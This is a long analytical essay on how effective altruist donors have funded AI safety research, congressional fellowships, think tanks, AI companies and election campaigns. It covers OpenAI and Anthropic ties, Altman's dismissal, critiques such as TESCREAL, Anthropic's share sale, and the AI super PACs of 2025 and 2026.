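According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people to work on the problem. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

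Few people control this money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. A little over $200 million of that came from other donors, so Moskovitz and Tuna supplied roughly four-fifths through their foundation, Good Ventures. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

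Speed helps if powerful AI is only a few years away, as Coefficient Giving thinks it may be, but it also leaves less time for anyone to object. In the letter, the chief executive warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat the groups they support "almost like subcontractors". That worry is sensible, but addressing it this way depends on the funder restraining itself.

Among AI companies, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, on all subjects, and OpenAI reported less than $2 million. Coefficient Giving's $168 million for that year is much larger, but most of its AI money does not go toward persuading officials. For example, technical safety research received $157 million in 2025, and the largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million in 2026, went to Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

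Lobbying reports also leave out most of what companies spend on politics, such as advertising and donations to think tanks. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes $100 million political committees, allied non-profits and multi-million-dollar advertising campaigns that the industry launched in 2025. The available totals for the two sides cover different activities, so nobody can say precisely which side spends more on influencing AI policy. The industry has far more money available for political fights, although the existential-risk network pays for far more research.

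### How a funded fellowship works

Think tanks advise from outside, but a fellow sits in a government office and does the work of its staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the best-known source of AI fellows, grew out of a programme that Open Philanthropy set up to place people with an interest in AI and biotechnology in Washington from 2022. Horizon now runs its fellowship as follows:

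1. Horizon selects the applicants and trains them in how policy is made. Most have backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to a profile in the Chronicle of Philanthropy.
2. It helps each fellow find a host, which may be a congressional office, a federal department or a think tank.
3. It pays the fellow, usually for one or two years, so the host gets a specialist for nothing.
4. The host assigns the work, which can include AI legislation.
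5. When the fellowship ends, the host or another office may hire the fellow.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave the nonprofit, Horizon, its first $2.9 million, and that Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on donations from wealthy people in the technology industry. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay fellows while they work in government.

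Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican offices in Congress, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce. The influence of a placement can outlast the fellowship. Founders Pledge noted in a favourable review, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that every fellow who had finished the programme by then had stayed in policy or public service.

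### The Politico investigations

Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) brought these arrangements to wide attention that October. He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Some worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which both handle AI bills, and others worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. He also reported critics' fear that the network was distracting Congress from AI's present harms.

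Lazzaro (2023) went further in a Fortune newsletter, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong for the placements, since Bordelon found many of them on Horizon's website and Open Philanthropy publishes its grants. Still, someone reading about a senator's AI bill might not have known that a donor with strong views on AI was paying someone in that senator's office.

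The ethics objection came from Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He thinks it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest, and he described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy is a philanthropic funder, not an AI company, though it has links to several. But the objection does not depend on a financial interest, because a donor who hopes to prevent extinction also wants particular laws, and may want them more strongly than a donor who hopes to make money.

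Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, thought such an interest was at work. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were drafting a plan to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. According to The New American, a conservative magazine that summarised Bordelon's article, Raji argued that Open Philanthropy was promoting licensing and that licensing would entrench the few firms able to comply. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the funder, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups. Which firms licensing would favour depends on how the law is drafted, and Congress never passed the senators' plan.

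Levine also said Open Philanthropy was separate from Horizon and had no say in how it screened, trained or placed fellows. Horizon's founders had at first worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own organisation and pay the fellows directly. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, has donors of many political views, and does not screen applicants for ideology. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some fellows doubt the case for effective altruism, and a few have published essays against predictions of an AI apocalypse.

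Politico reported on RAND that December. The most telling evidence of RAND's influence is a remark by Matheny, quoted in the Washington Examiner. He told RAND's staff at an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". He expected the action within a week, and Biden signed his order on AI on 30 October. The article concludes that RAND significantly influenced the Biden administration's AI policy. That goes further than Matheny's remark, since "informed" could mean that RAND supplied a paragraph or only a footnote.

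The October gift can hardly have paid for analysis that officials already had, though the April gift might have. Matheny and some of his colleagues had also worked in the White House before joining RAND, so officials might well have called them even without a grant.

### From placement to control

Critics and defenders often fail to answer each other's arguments because they are discussing different claims. The table lists these claims in order of how much each would prove if true.

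| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Effective altruist donors paid for think tanks and government staff | Grant records and Horizon's list of fellows |
| Fellows worked on policies their main donor cares about | Horizon's own profiles of its fellows |
| RAND's analysis reached officials who were preparing Biden's order | Matheny's statement to his staff |
| A fellow caused a bill to say something it would not otherwise have said | None |
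| A donor told a fellow or a think tank what to recommend | None |

The profiles in the second row concern export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. One fellow spent her time at the House Foreign Affairs Committee "supporting export controls". Another worked at the Commerce Department office that administers the controls and studied whether they could reduce risks from AI combined with biology. Many effective altruists favour such controls, but so do conservatives who want to slow China's military. The House committee was full of China hawks and would have supported the controls without her.

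A 2025 bill shows how hard it is to establish whether a fellow influenced legislation. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy the best chips ahead of foreign ones. The Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill and got no reply. Even if the fellow wrote the whole bill, Banks chose to introduce it and may have wanted something like it anyway. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final law.

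To settle such a case, an investigator would need drafts and emails showing what the fellow proposed, what the senator already wanted, and whether anyone at Horizon or its donors had been in touch. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can seldom get these records. The empty rows are therefore only weak evidence that no such influence occurred.

Influence also doesn't require orders. Horizon chooses people who already care about emerging technology and shows them which questions experts consider important. Those people know that many of the jobs open to them afterwards are at organisations that share Horizon's donors. A busy senator with one AI specialist will tend to hear about the problems that specialist finds interesting. This is the most plausible version of the critics' charge, and is compatible with everything Horizon and Levine said in reply.

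The network got little for its money in federal policy, though, which suggests that it did not control it. Congress passed no licensing law and no general law on frontier AI. In 2024 IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch were backing a campaign against strict rules, which was soon winning. By then Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that AI "freaked" him out, was leading the House task force on AI and wanted to know exactly what threat a law would stop. Trump revoked the executive order that RAND had informed. By September 2026, as Forlini describes, his officials were attacking effective altruism by name.

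These defeats show that the network did not control policy, though it could still have influenced it at particular moments. Its influence was probably greatest in 2023, when few officials understood the technology and companies had barely begun to lobby about catastrophic risks. The experts available that year had often trained or worked at organizations that one funder had paid for.

### Other privately funded fellows

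Private groups have paid for fellows in Congress for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's largest general scientific society, has run a fellowship programme since 1973. Societies of chemists, physicists and engineers, which have views on research budgets, sponsor many of its congressional fellows. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which campaigns on public health, pays for health professionals to work on health policy. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016 with money from several foundations. In the executive branch, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with large investments in AI, helped fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration.

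AI companies have also paid for fellows. In 2023 the AAAS placed six AI specialists in Senate offices with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Those companies stood to gain or lose money from bills the fellows might work on, a more conventional conflict of interest than Horizon's. Any rule that bars Horizon's fellows from working on AI legislation should bar these fellows too.

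Horizon's arrangement is therefore ordinary, but its reliance on one donor is less so. When a chemists' society and a physicists' society each pay for a fellow, neither has much influence over Congress's agenda. Moskovitz and Tuna have been the main funders of Horizon and CSET, and have also supported RAND, which advises on AI policy and hosts Horizon's fellows. A congressional aide who checks a Horizon fellow's advice with experts at CSET and RAND may think three independent sources agree.

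A rule requiring offices to disclose who pays each fellow would help with this and cost very little, but it would not reduce the demand for free specialists. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific questions for more than 20 years. Members who want an AI expert but cannot afford one will keep accepting specialists paid by someone else.

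## Ties to the AI companies, 2015 to 2026

Critics of the Washington fellowships suspected that the fellowships' funder, Open Philanthropy, had an interest in the AI industry. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and people close to the funder later helped to found, finance or staff Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Many of these people feared that advanced AI could kill everyone, and they went to the companies partly for that reason.

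### OpenAI's founding argument

In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December he, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI to build such intelligence. They expected someone to build it eventually, and Google already owned DeepMind, then the leading lab. They made OpenAI a nonprofit so that it would not have to put profit first, and they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

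Spreading AI widely makes it harder for one company or government to dominate everyone else. But it does nothing to stop AI systems from escaping control, and it makes misuse easier if anyone can get a model that helps design a pathogen. Open Philanthropy had doubts about wide distribution from the start. Its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) said that wide distribution might reduce the risks or increase them, for example if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secret. By then OpenAI had said that it would eventually keep some technology private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them.

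### The $30 million grant

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years and received no shares. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director oversaw its work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the few organisations building it would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. Its technical advisers thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best placed. It also thought a funder with a board seat could encourage safety research at a lab, and that a respected lab's example would make such research more respectable elsewhere. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

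In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the benefit to the company was an endorsement from people known for worrying about AI. Open Philanthropy had hoped that OpenAI's prestige would help safety research, but the partnership could just as easily improve OpenAI's reputation by associating it with the safety movement.

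The personal ties were unusually close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, but did not say whether Dario Amodei and Christiano were among the advisers who had recommended OpenAI. The advisers were right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, but a funder with such close ties cannot easily know whether it would have made the same decision about strangers.

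Commenters in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the effective altruists' forum, considered whether the grant sped up AI. One who had talked to Karnofsky thought it virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, but that it would probably have sought outside investment and created its for-profit arm before 2019. Another compared the research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance of a breakthrough each time. With those invented numbers, an extra $30 million raises the chance of at least one breakthrough from 63% to 73% for a lab that already has $100 million, but makes almost no difference to a lab with $1 billion.

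OpenAI's founders had spoken of up to $1 billion in funding. But Musk, the main early donor, gave only $38 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore a large sum for OpenAI at the time, though Microsoft invested far more in 2019, $1 billion.

The benefits are just as hard to trace. The commenter wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to think about them, but did not name a decision that Karnofsky had changed.

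### Anthropic's early staff and investors

Dario Amodei rose to lead research at OpenAI but came to distrust Altman. According to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, his safety team worried before OpenAI began training GPT-3 that the model might match human intelligence. Their concerns delayed Microsoft's investment by months. Amodei also feared that Altman would end up controlling the most powerful AI. In 2021 Amodei and six others, including Daniela, founded Anthropic.

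Several of Anthropic's early investors came from the existential-risk network. Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier funded Eliezer Yudkowsky's work, led the company's $124 million first round, according to Huxiu's *起底Anthropic前史* (2026), a hostile Chinese commentary. Dustin Moskovitz also invested early. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million, and after FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold the stake.

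Anthropic's staff had similar links to effective altruism. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that traced Dario Amodei's interest in GiveWell back to 2008. In a 2010 guest post for GiveWell, Amodei explained how he had weighed adult deaths against infant deaths before giving away $10,000. Daniela Amodei married Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, and their wedding website said both were "excited about effective altruism".

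Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei identifies as an effective altruist. Dario said in 2023 that he was not one, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Shultz finds these denials absurd. They are easier to believe if "effective altruist" means a member of a movement than if it means someone who reasons about charity as Dario did in 2010. Both also had an obvious reason to avoid the label after FTX collapsed. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports their position alongside TIME's finding of deep ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

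### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

Two of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive had links to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, and Tasha McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism. During the crisis, the directors asked Dario Amodei whether he would merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and he declined. Many people concluded that effective altruists had tried to destroy OpenAI to save the world.

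Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and testimony at the 2026 trial supports a less dramatic account. Toner said that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, had started the discussions. She testified that the board acted on a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty, rather than any one event (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

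Safety was part of the dispute too. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the release of GPT-4 in India among the board's warning signs, and says that Altman lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. Toner had published a paper that implied criticism of OpenAI's safety work. She learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he was dishonest, and Altman said he did not agree. The jury found against Musk, but it did not rule on whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

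Sutskever and Murati supplied much of the case against Altman, so effective altruism cannot have been the whole cause. Any board might dismiss a chief executive it believed was misleading it, but directors who thought OpenAI's products might one day be catastrophic had an extra reason to insist on honesty about safety. The testimony does not show how much this affected Toner's or McCauley's vote. There is no public evidence that a donor or an effective altruist organisation directed them.

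The episode also weakened the case for seeking influence through board seats. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman and used it, but the staff and Microsoft could build the same technology elsewhere.

### The case for working inside

People who join AI companies out of concern for safety usually assume that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever they do, and they would rather it be careful people. Shultz quotes CNN's version of this reasoning, that "it is important for the 'good guys' to control the technology". A careful company at the frontier might also set an example that others follow, and its researchers can study the most capable models directly. Outsiders often lack this access. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, asked companies for their models' weights and did not get them.

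Anthropic can claim some success in getting other AI companies to adopt safety policies. In September 2023 it published a policy that required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later issued their own policies, 16 companies promised similar plans in Seoul, and California required large developers to publish them. Government pressure might have led companies to write such plans anyway, but Anthropic probably got them to do it sooner.

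But a new competitor may also bring dangerous AI closer. In one of Bostrom's models, safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so a 20% risk would fall to 18% after a year. At that rate, a company that speeds up superintelligence by one year must lower the risk by a tenth through its own carefulness to make up for the lost research, or by 19% if it speeds things up by two years. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic or OpenAI accelerated AI, or how much safer either made it.

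The history partly supports Gebru's charge that effective altruists helped create a race. OpenAI's founders thought they would be more responsible than Google, and Anthropic's founders thought they would be more responsible than OpenAI. Each company became another well-funded competitor, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT pushed the others to move faster. But Google, Meta and Chinese firms had commercial reasons to build powerful AI without help from effective altruists. Karnofsky has acknowledged that, all else being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare.

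Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, thinks even the best available AI company may not be good enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with taking stands that hurt its interests and with a relatively strong safety culture. He thinks the company's approach may succeed if safety mainly requires competence and care. If the technical problems go well beyond that, he considers the outlook grim for everyone, even with the most careful company in the lead.

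### Leaving or staying

Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step estimate of the risk rose above 10%, moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares vested, and wrote in a public post that the AI labs were gambling with humanity's survival. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, reports in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that more than 100 million people read the post within a day. He objects that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the industry, and that effective altruists helped to stage the publicity. Even if Goertzel is right about the publicity, Coxon still gave up the shares, and Goertzel accepts that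 Coxon's fear seems sincere.

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio urged other safety-minded employees to leave too, in the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The objection that the companies would carry on with less careful staff is persuasive for one employee who is easy to replace, but much less so if hundreds of skilled researchers left together. Employees who stay can press for change, as those who signed the 2026 letter on slowing down did, but they have to do it while building the technology that worries them.

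### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres doubt that the people who fear AI and the people who want to build it are really opponents. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they consider a single bundle:

- Transhumanism, which favours using technology to overcome human biological limits.
- Extropianism, an optimistic branch of transhumanism from the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman AI will transform the world, and the wish to bring this about safely.
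- Cosmism, in a modern form that looks forward to spreading intelligence through space.
- Rationalism, meaning the community around LessWrong.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism.

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (First Monday, 2024), Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that enthusiasts who promise utopia and "doomers" who predict extinction both treat superhuman AI as inevitable and all-important. In their view, either belief can justify spending vast sums on the technology, and people harmed by current systems then get little attention.

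The acronym TESCREAL describes some individuals well but is much weaker as a description of everyone involved. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both transhumanists before they became known for warning about AI, and OpenAI's founders combined fear of superhuman AI with a plan to build it. But Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, objected that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as one movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist." Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the idea a conspiracy theory that joins people with incompatible beliefs.

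Yudkowsky fits Gebru and Torres's theory poorly, because he now wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. A donor who pays for bednets may have no opinion about space. The link to eugenics, even where it is historically accurate, does not establish whether AI is dangerous. Gebru and Torres are most convincing about money, because people in this network did help finance companies whose products they feared.

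### Utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, fears extinction from AI as much as most effective altruists do. He nevertheless thinks that some of them are making it more likely. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he directs his argument at total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest sum of well-being for all sentient beings:

1. AI systems may come to have feelings, and might experience far more pleasure from the same resources than humans can.
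2. An impartial utilitarian would then give most or all resources to them, even if humans died out as a result.
3. Many influential people at AI companies lean toward this view.
4. If they ever had to choose between keeping humans safe and allowing an immensely happy population of AI systems, some might gamble with human survival.

Bostrom's definitions support the first half of this argument. He defined existential risk by the fate of intelligent life originating on Earth, so a future in which happy AI systems replaced humanity need not count as a catastrophe. Hendrycks also cites a paper by Shulman and Bostrom that discusses giving 99.99% of resources to such AI systems and 0.01% to humans. The supercluster Bostrom discussed has 10¹³ stars, so humans would get a billion of them and be richer than they have ever been. Hendrycks replies that nobody could control the outcome so precisely.

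Hendrycks's evidence about the companies is weaker. He lists Dario Amodei's former house-share with Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky, and the former marriage of Anthropic's Amanda Askell to William MacAskill. These ties don't show what any of them believes about replacing humanity. Hendrycks also relies on an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction on the grounds that AI would be morally superior, but he admits that perhaps none of the people he names would accept it.

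Effective altruists answered Hendrycks in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion. One pointed out that their movement is almost obsessed with preventing human extinction, and that a utilitarian may doubt whether AI systems can be happy. Another observed that an uncontrolled superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals and would not maximise anybody's well-being, so even someone who wanted happy machines would first have to make AI safe. They also attacked Hendrycks's alternative, "Eigenism", under which people care more for those closely connected to them. One commenter read its founding paper as implying that the family dog would count for about 75% as much as all strangers from other cultures combined.

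The replies make a deliberate plan to replace humanity look unlikely, but the worry remains that a few employees with unusual moral views are shaping systems that billions of people will use. Hendrycks wants the government to block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies once AI can do more of the research. That would give the government a dangerous power to judge employees by their philosophy.

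### The share sale and its donations

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The table gives the expected donations at that price.

| Source of donations | Value at $83 a share | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company owns the fund and has set no timetable for giving |
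| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $46 billion | Up to three shares for each share that an employee pledges |
| 80% of the seven founders' shares | $112 billion | Pledges are "voluntary, revocable" and not legally binding |

Nobody knows how much of this will reach causes linked to effective altruism. Torres (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that the movement will receive many billions of dollars. But employees have many interests, and money can stay in donor-advised funds for years. If a tenth of the employees' shares and matching gifts went to such causes, the total would be $6.6 billion, roughly six times what Coefficient Giving directed to all its causes in 2025.

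Some recipients are already preparing for more donations. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of smaller donors, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with one for work on transformative AI. The old fund had given out just under $35 million since 2017. EA Funds cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving across all causes, and it expects a shortage of organisations able to use the money. Global health may also benefit. In Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Peter Singer called the new wealth "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty.

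On the day trading began, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead. One counterargument is that Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed. But the campaign to ban superintelligence came from the Future of Life Institute, which denies any affiliation with effective altruism, and Williams is mainly concerned with what happens next.

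The company's fund, the employees' pledges and the matching gifts together come to about 1.6 billion shares, so every $1 fall in the share price removes about $1.6 billion from future donations. A law that paused the training of frontier models would probably lower the price by far more than $1. A nonprofit that campaigned for such a law would be asking its donors to support a policy that shrinks their gifts, and its staff might avoid the subject without being told to.

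Pollard reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The nonprofit still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. Donors could largely solve that problem by selling their shares as soon as the restrictions on sale end and reinvesting the money elsewhere. Having thousands of donors would also make the movement less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, although many of the new donors would work for the same company.

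## Elections and the attack on effective altruism, 2022 to 2026

Sam Bankman-Fried supplied most of the movement's money for American elections before Anthropic's employees had shares to pledge. He gave about $5 million to groups that supported Joe Biden in 2020 and roughly $40 million in the 2022 election cycle, nearly all of it to Democrats. He later said he had given Republicans about as much through groups that do not disclose their donors. He said he wanted to elect people who would prepare the country for the next pandemic.

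Bankman-Fried spent the most on Carrick Flynn, a candidate who had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and at CSET but had never held office. In 2022 Flynn entered the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent more than $10 million supporting him. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with the candidate. Flynn's rivals criticized the cryptocurrency money. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with 37% of the vote. Flynn came second with 18%, or about 13,000 votes. The super PAC spent more than $750 per vote he received.

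The gamble might still have looked reasonable beforehand to someone who reasons by expected value. Suppose $10 million raised Flynn's chance of winning by ten percentage points, and having him in Congress raised the chance of a $10 billion pandemic programme by one point. The donor would then buy

0.10 × 0.01 × $10 billion = $10 million

of expected pandemic spending, exactly what the campaign cost. These numbers are invented, and the sum leaves out the harm to the movement's reputation if voters resent the money. That harm grew when FTX collapsed six months later and prosecutors said that customers' deposits had paid for political donations.

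### Accelerationists and "doomers"

By 2023 an organised opposition to effective altruism had formed in the technology industry. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, parodied effective altruism's name and urged people to develop technology as fast as they could. Its best-known founder was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted anonymously as "Beff Jezos". The technology blog Techdirt sums up the choice e/acc offers humanity as "accelerate or die".

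The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It listed both existential risk and tech ethics among the ideas it opposed, so it rejected both sides of the dispute over whether existential risk distracts from present harms. Andreessen wrote that holding back an AI that could have prevented deaths is "a form of murder". Bostrom had also counted the lives that would be lost to delay, but he weighed them against the chance of a catastrophe. Andreessen gave no figure for that chance, and his conclusion holds only if the chance is close to zero.

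A critic on Techdirt called Andreessen's manifesto fascism "in digital clothing", an odd description of a text that praises free markets. The critic's stronger objection was that Andreessen wanted markets, not democratic regulation, to decide which technologies people build. Someone who accepts that markets should decide this has no reason to ask whether a particular AI law is well drafted.

In 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who ran AI and cryptocurrency policy in Donald Trump's White House, attacked what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", his term for organisations linked to effective altruism that push for stricter AI rules. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks said that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate. He cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open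 Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage the risks and realise AI's "huge potential upsides".

The survey is poor evidence for Sacks's claim. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which published the figures, also reported 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands, where people don't blame campaigners in Washington for the result. The American figure had risen by four points since 2022, while warnings of extinction were becoming common.

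### Leading the Future and Public First

Opponents of strict AI rules launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025 with about $100 million. Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Both networks accept some regulation. They disagree most over whether a national law should override state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The table draws on *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

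| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic ($20 million in February 2026) |
| Aim | Light regulation under one national law | Binding safety rules for the leading AI companies |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

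Anthropic said it donated because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that super PACs on the other side accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The company answers that all AI developers, itself included, need more scrutiny. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies and their leading figures before the midterms, and treats all of it, including Anthropic's, as an attempt to buy influence.

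Public First is therefore not simply effective altruism's campaign arm. The New York Times, as quoted by Gizmodo, described some of its backers as "loosely tied to the effective altruism movement". Its nonprofit, Public First Action, does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money comes from effective altruists.

Leading the Future raised more money than the groups that favour regulation, but those groups spent more on candidates. In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). By Gage's count, industry-backed committees spent $27.9 million on the year's races and committees that favour regulation spent $44.4 million, though some of the latter belong to teachers' unions and Democratic donors who care more about who controls AI than about extinction.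 Stan puts the total for all sides higher, at $79 million. A large unspent fund can also influence politicians if they avoid supporting regulation for fear that the money will be spent against them next.

Voters often could not tell from the advertisements that AI was the issue. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online advertising campaigns. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate who "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, its Republican arm promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the network spent about $372,000 airing an advertisement for Gober that never explicitly mentioned AI.

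Public First did talk about AI, but its first advertisements focused on children and China. They backed Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill to protect children online and Senator Pete Ricketts's efforts to keep advanced chips from foreign rivals, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). That choice fits the October 2025 message test, in which Americans ranked children near the top and extinction last.

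### The Bores primary and the midterms

The networks' biggest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th District in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, came second, as Flynn had. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

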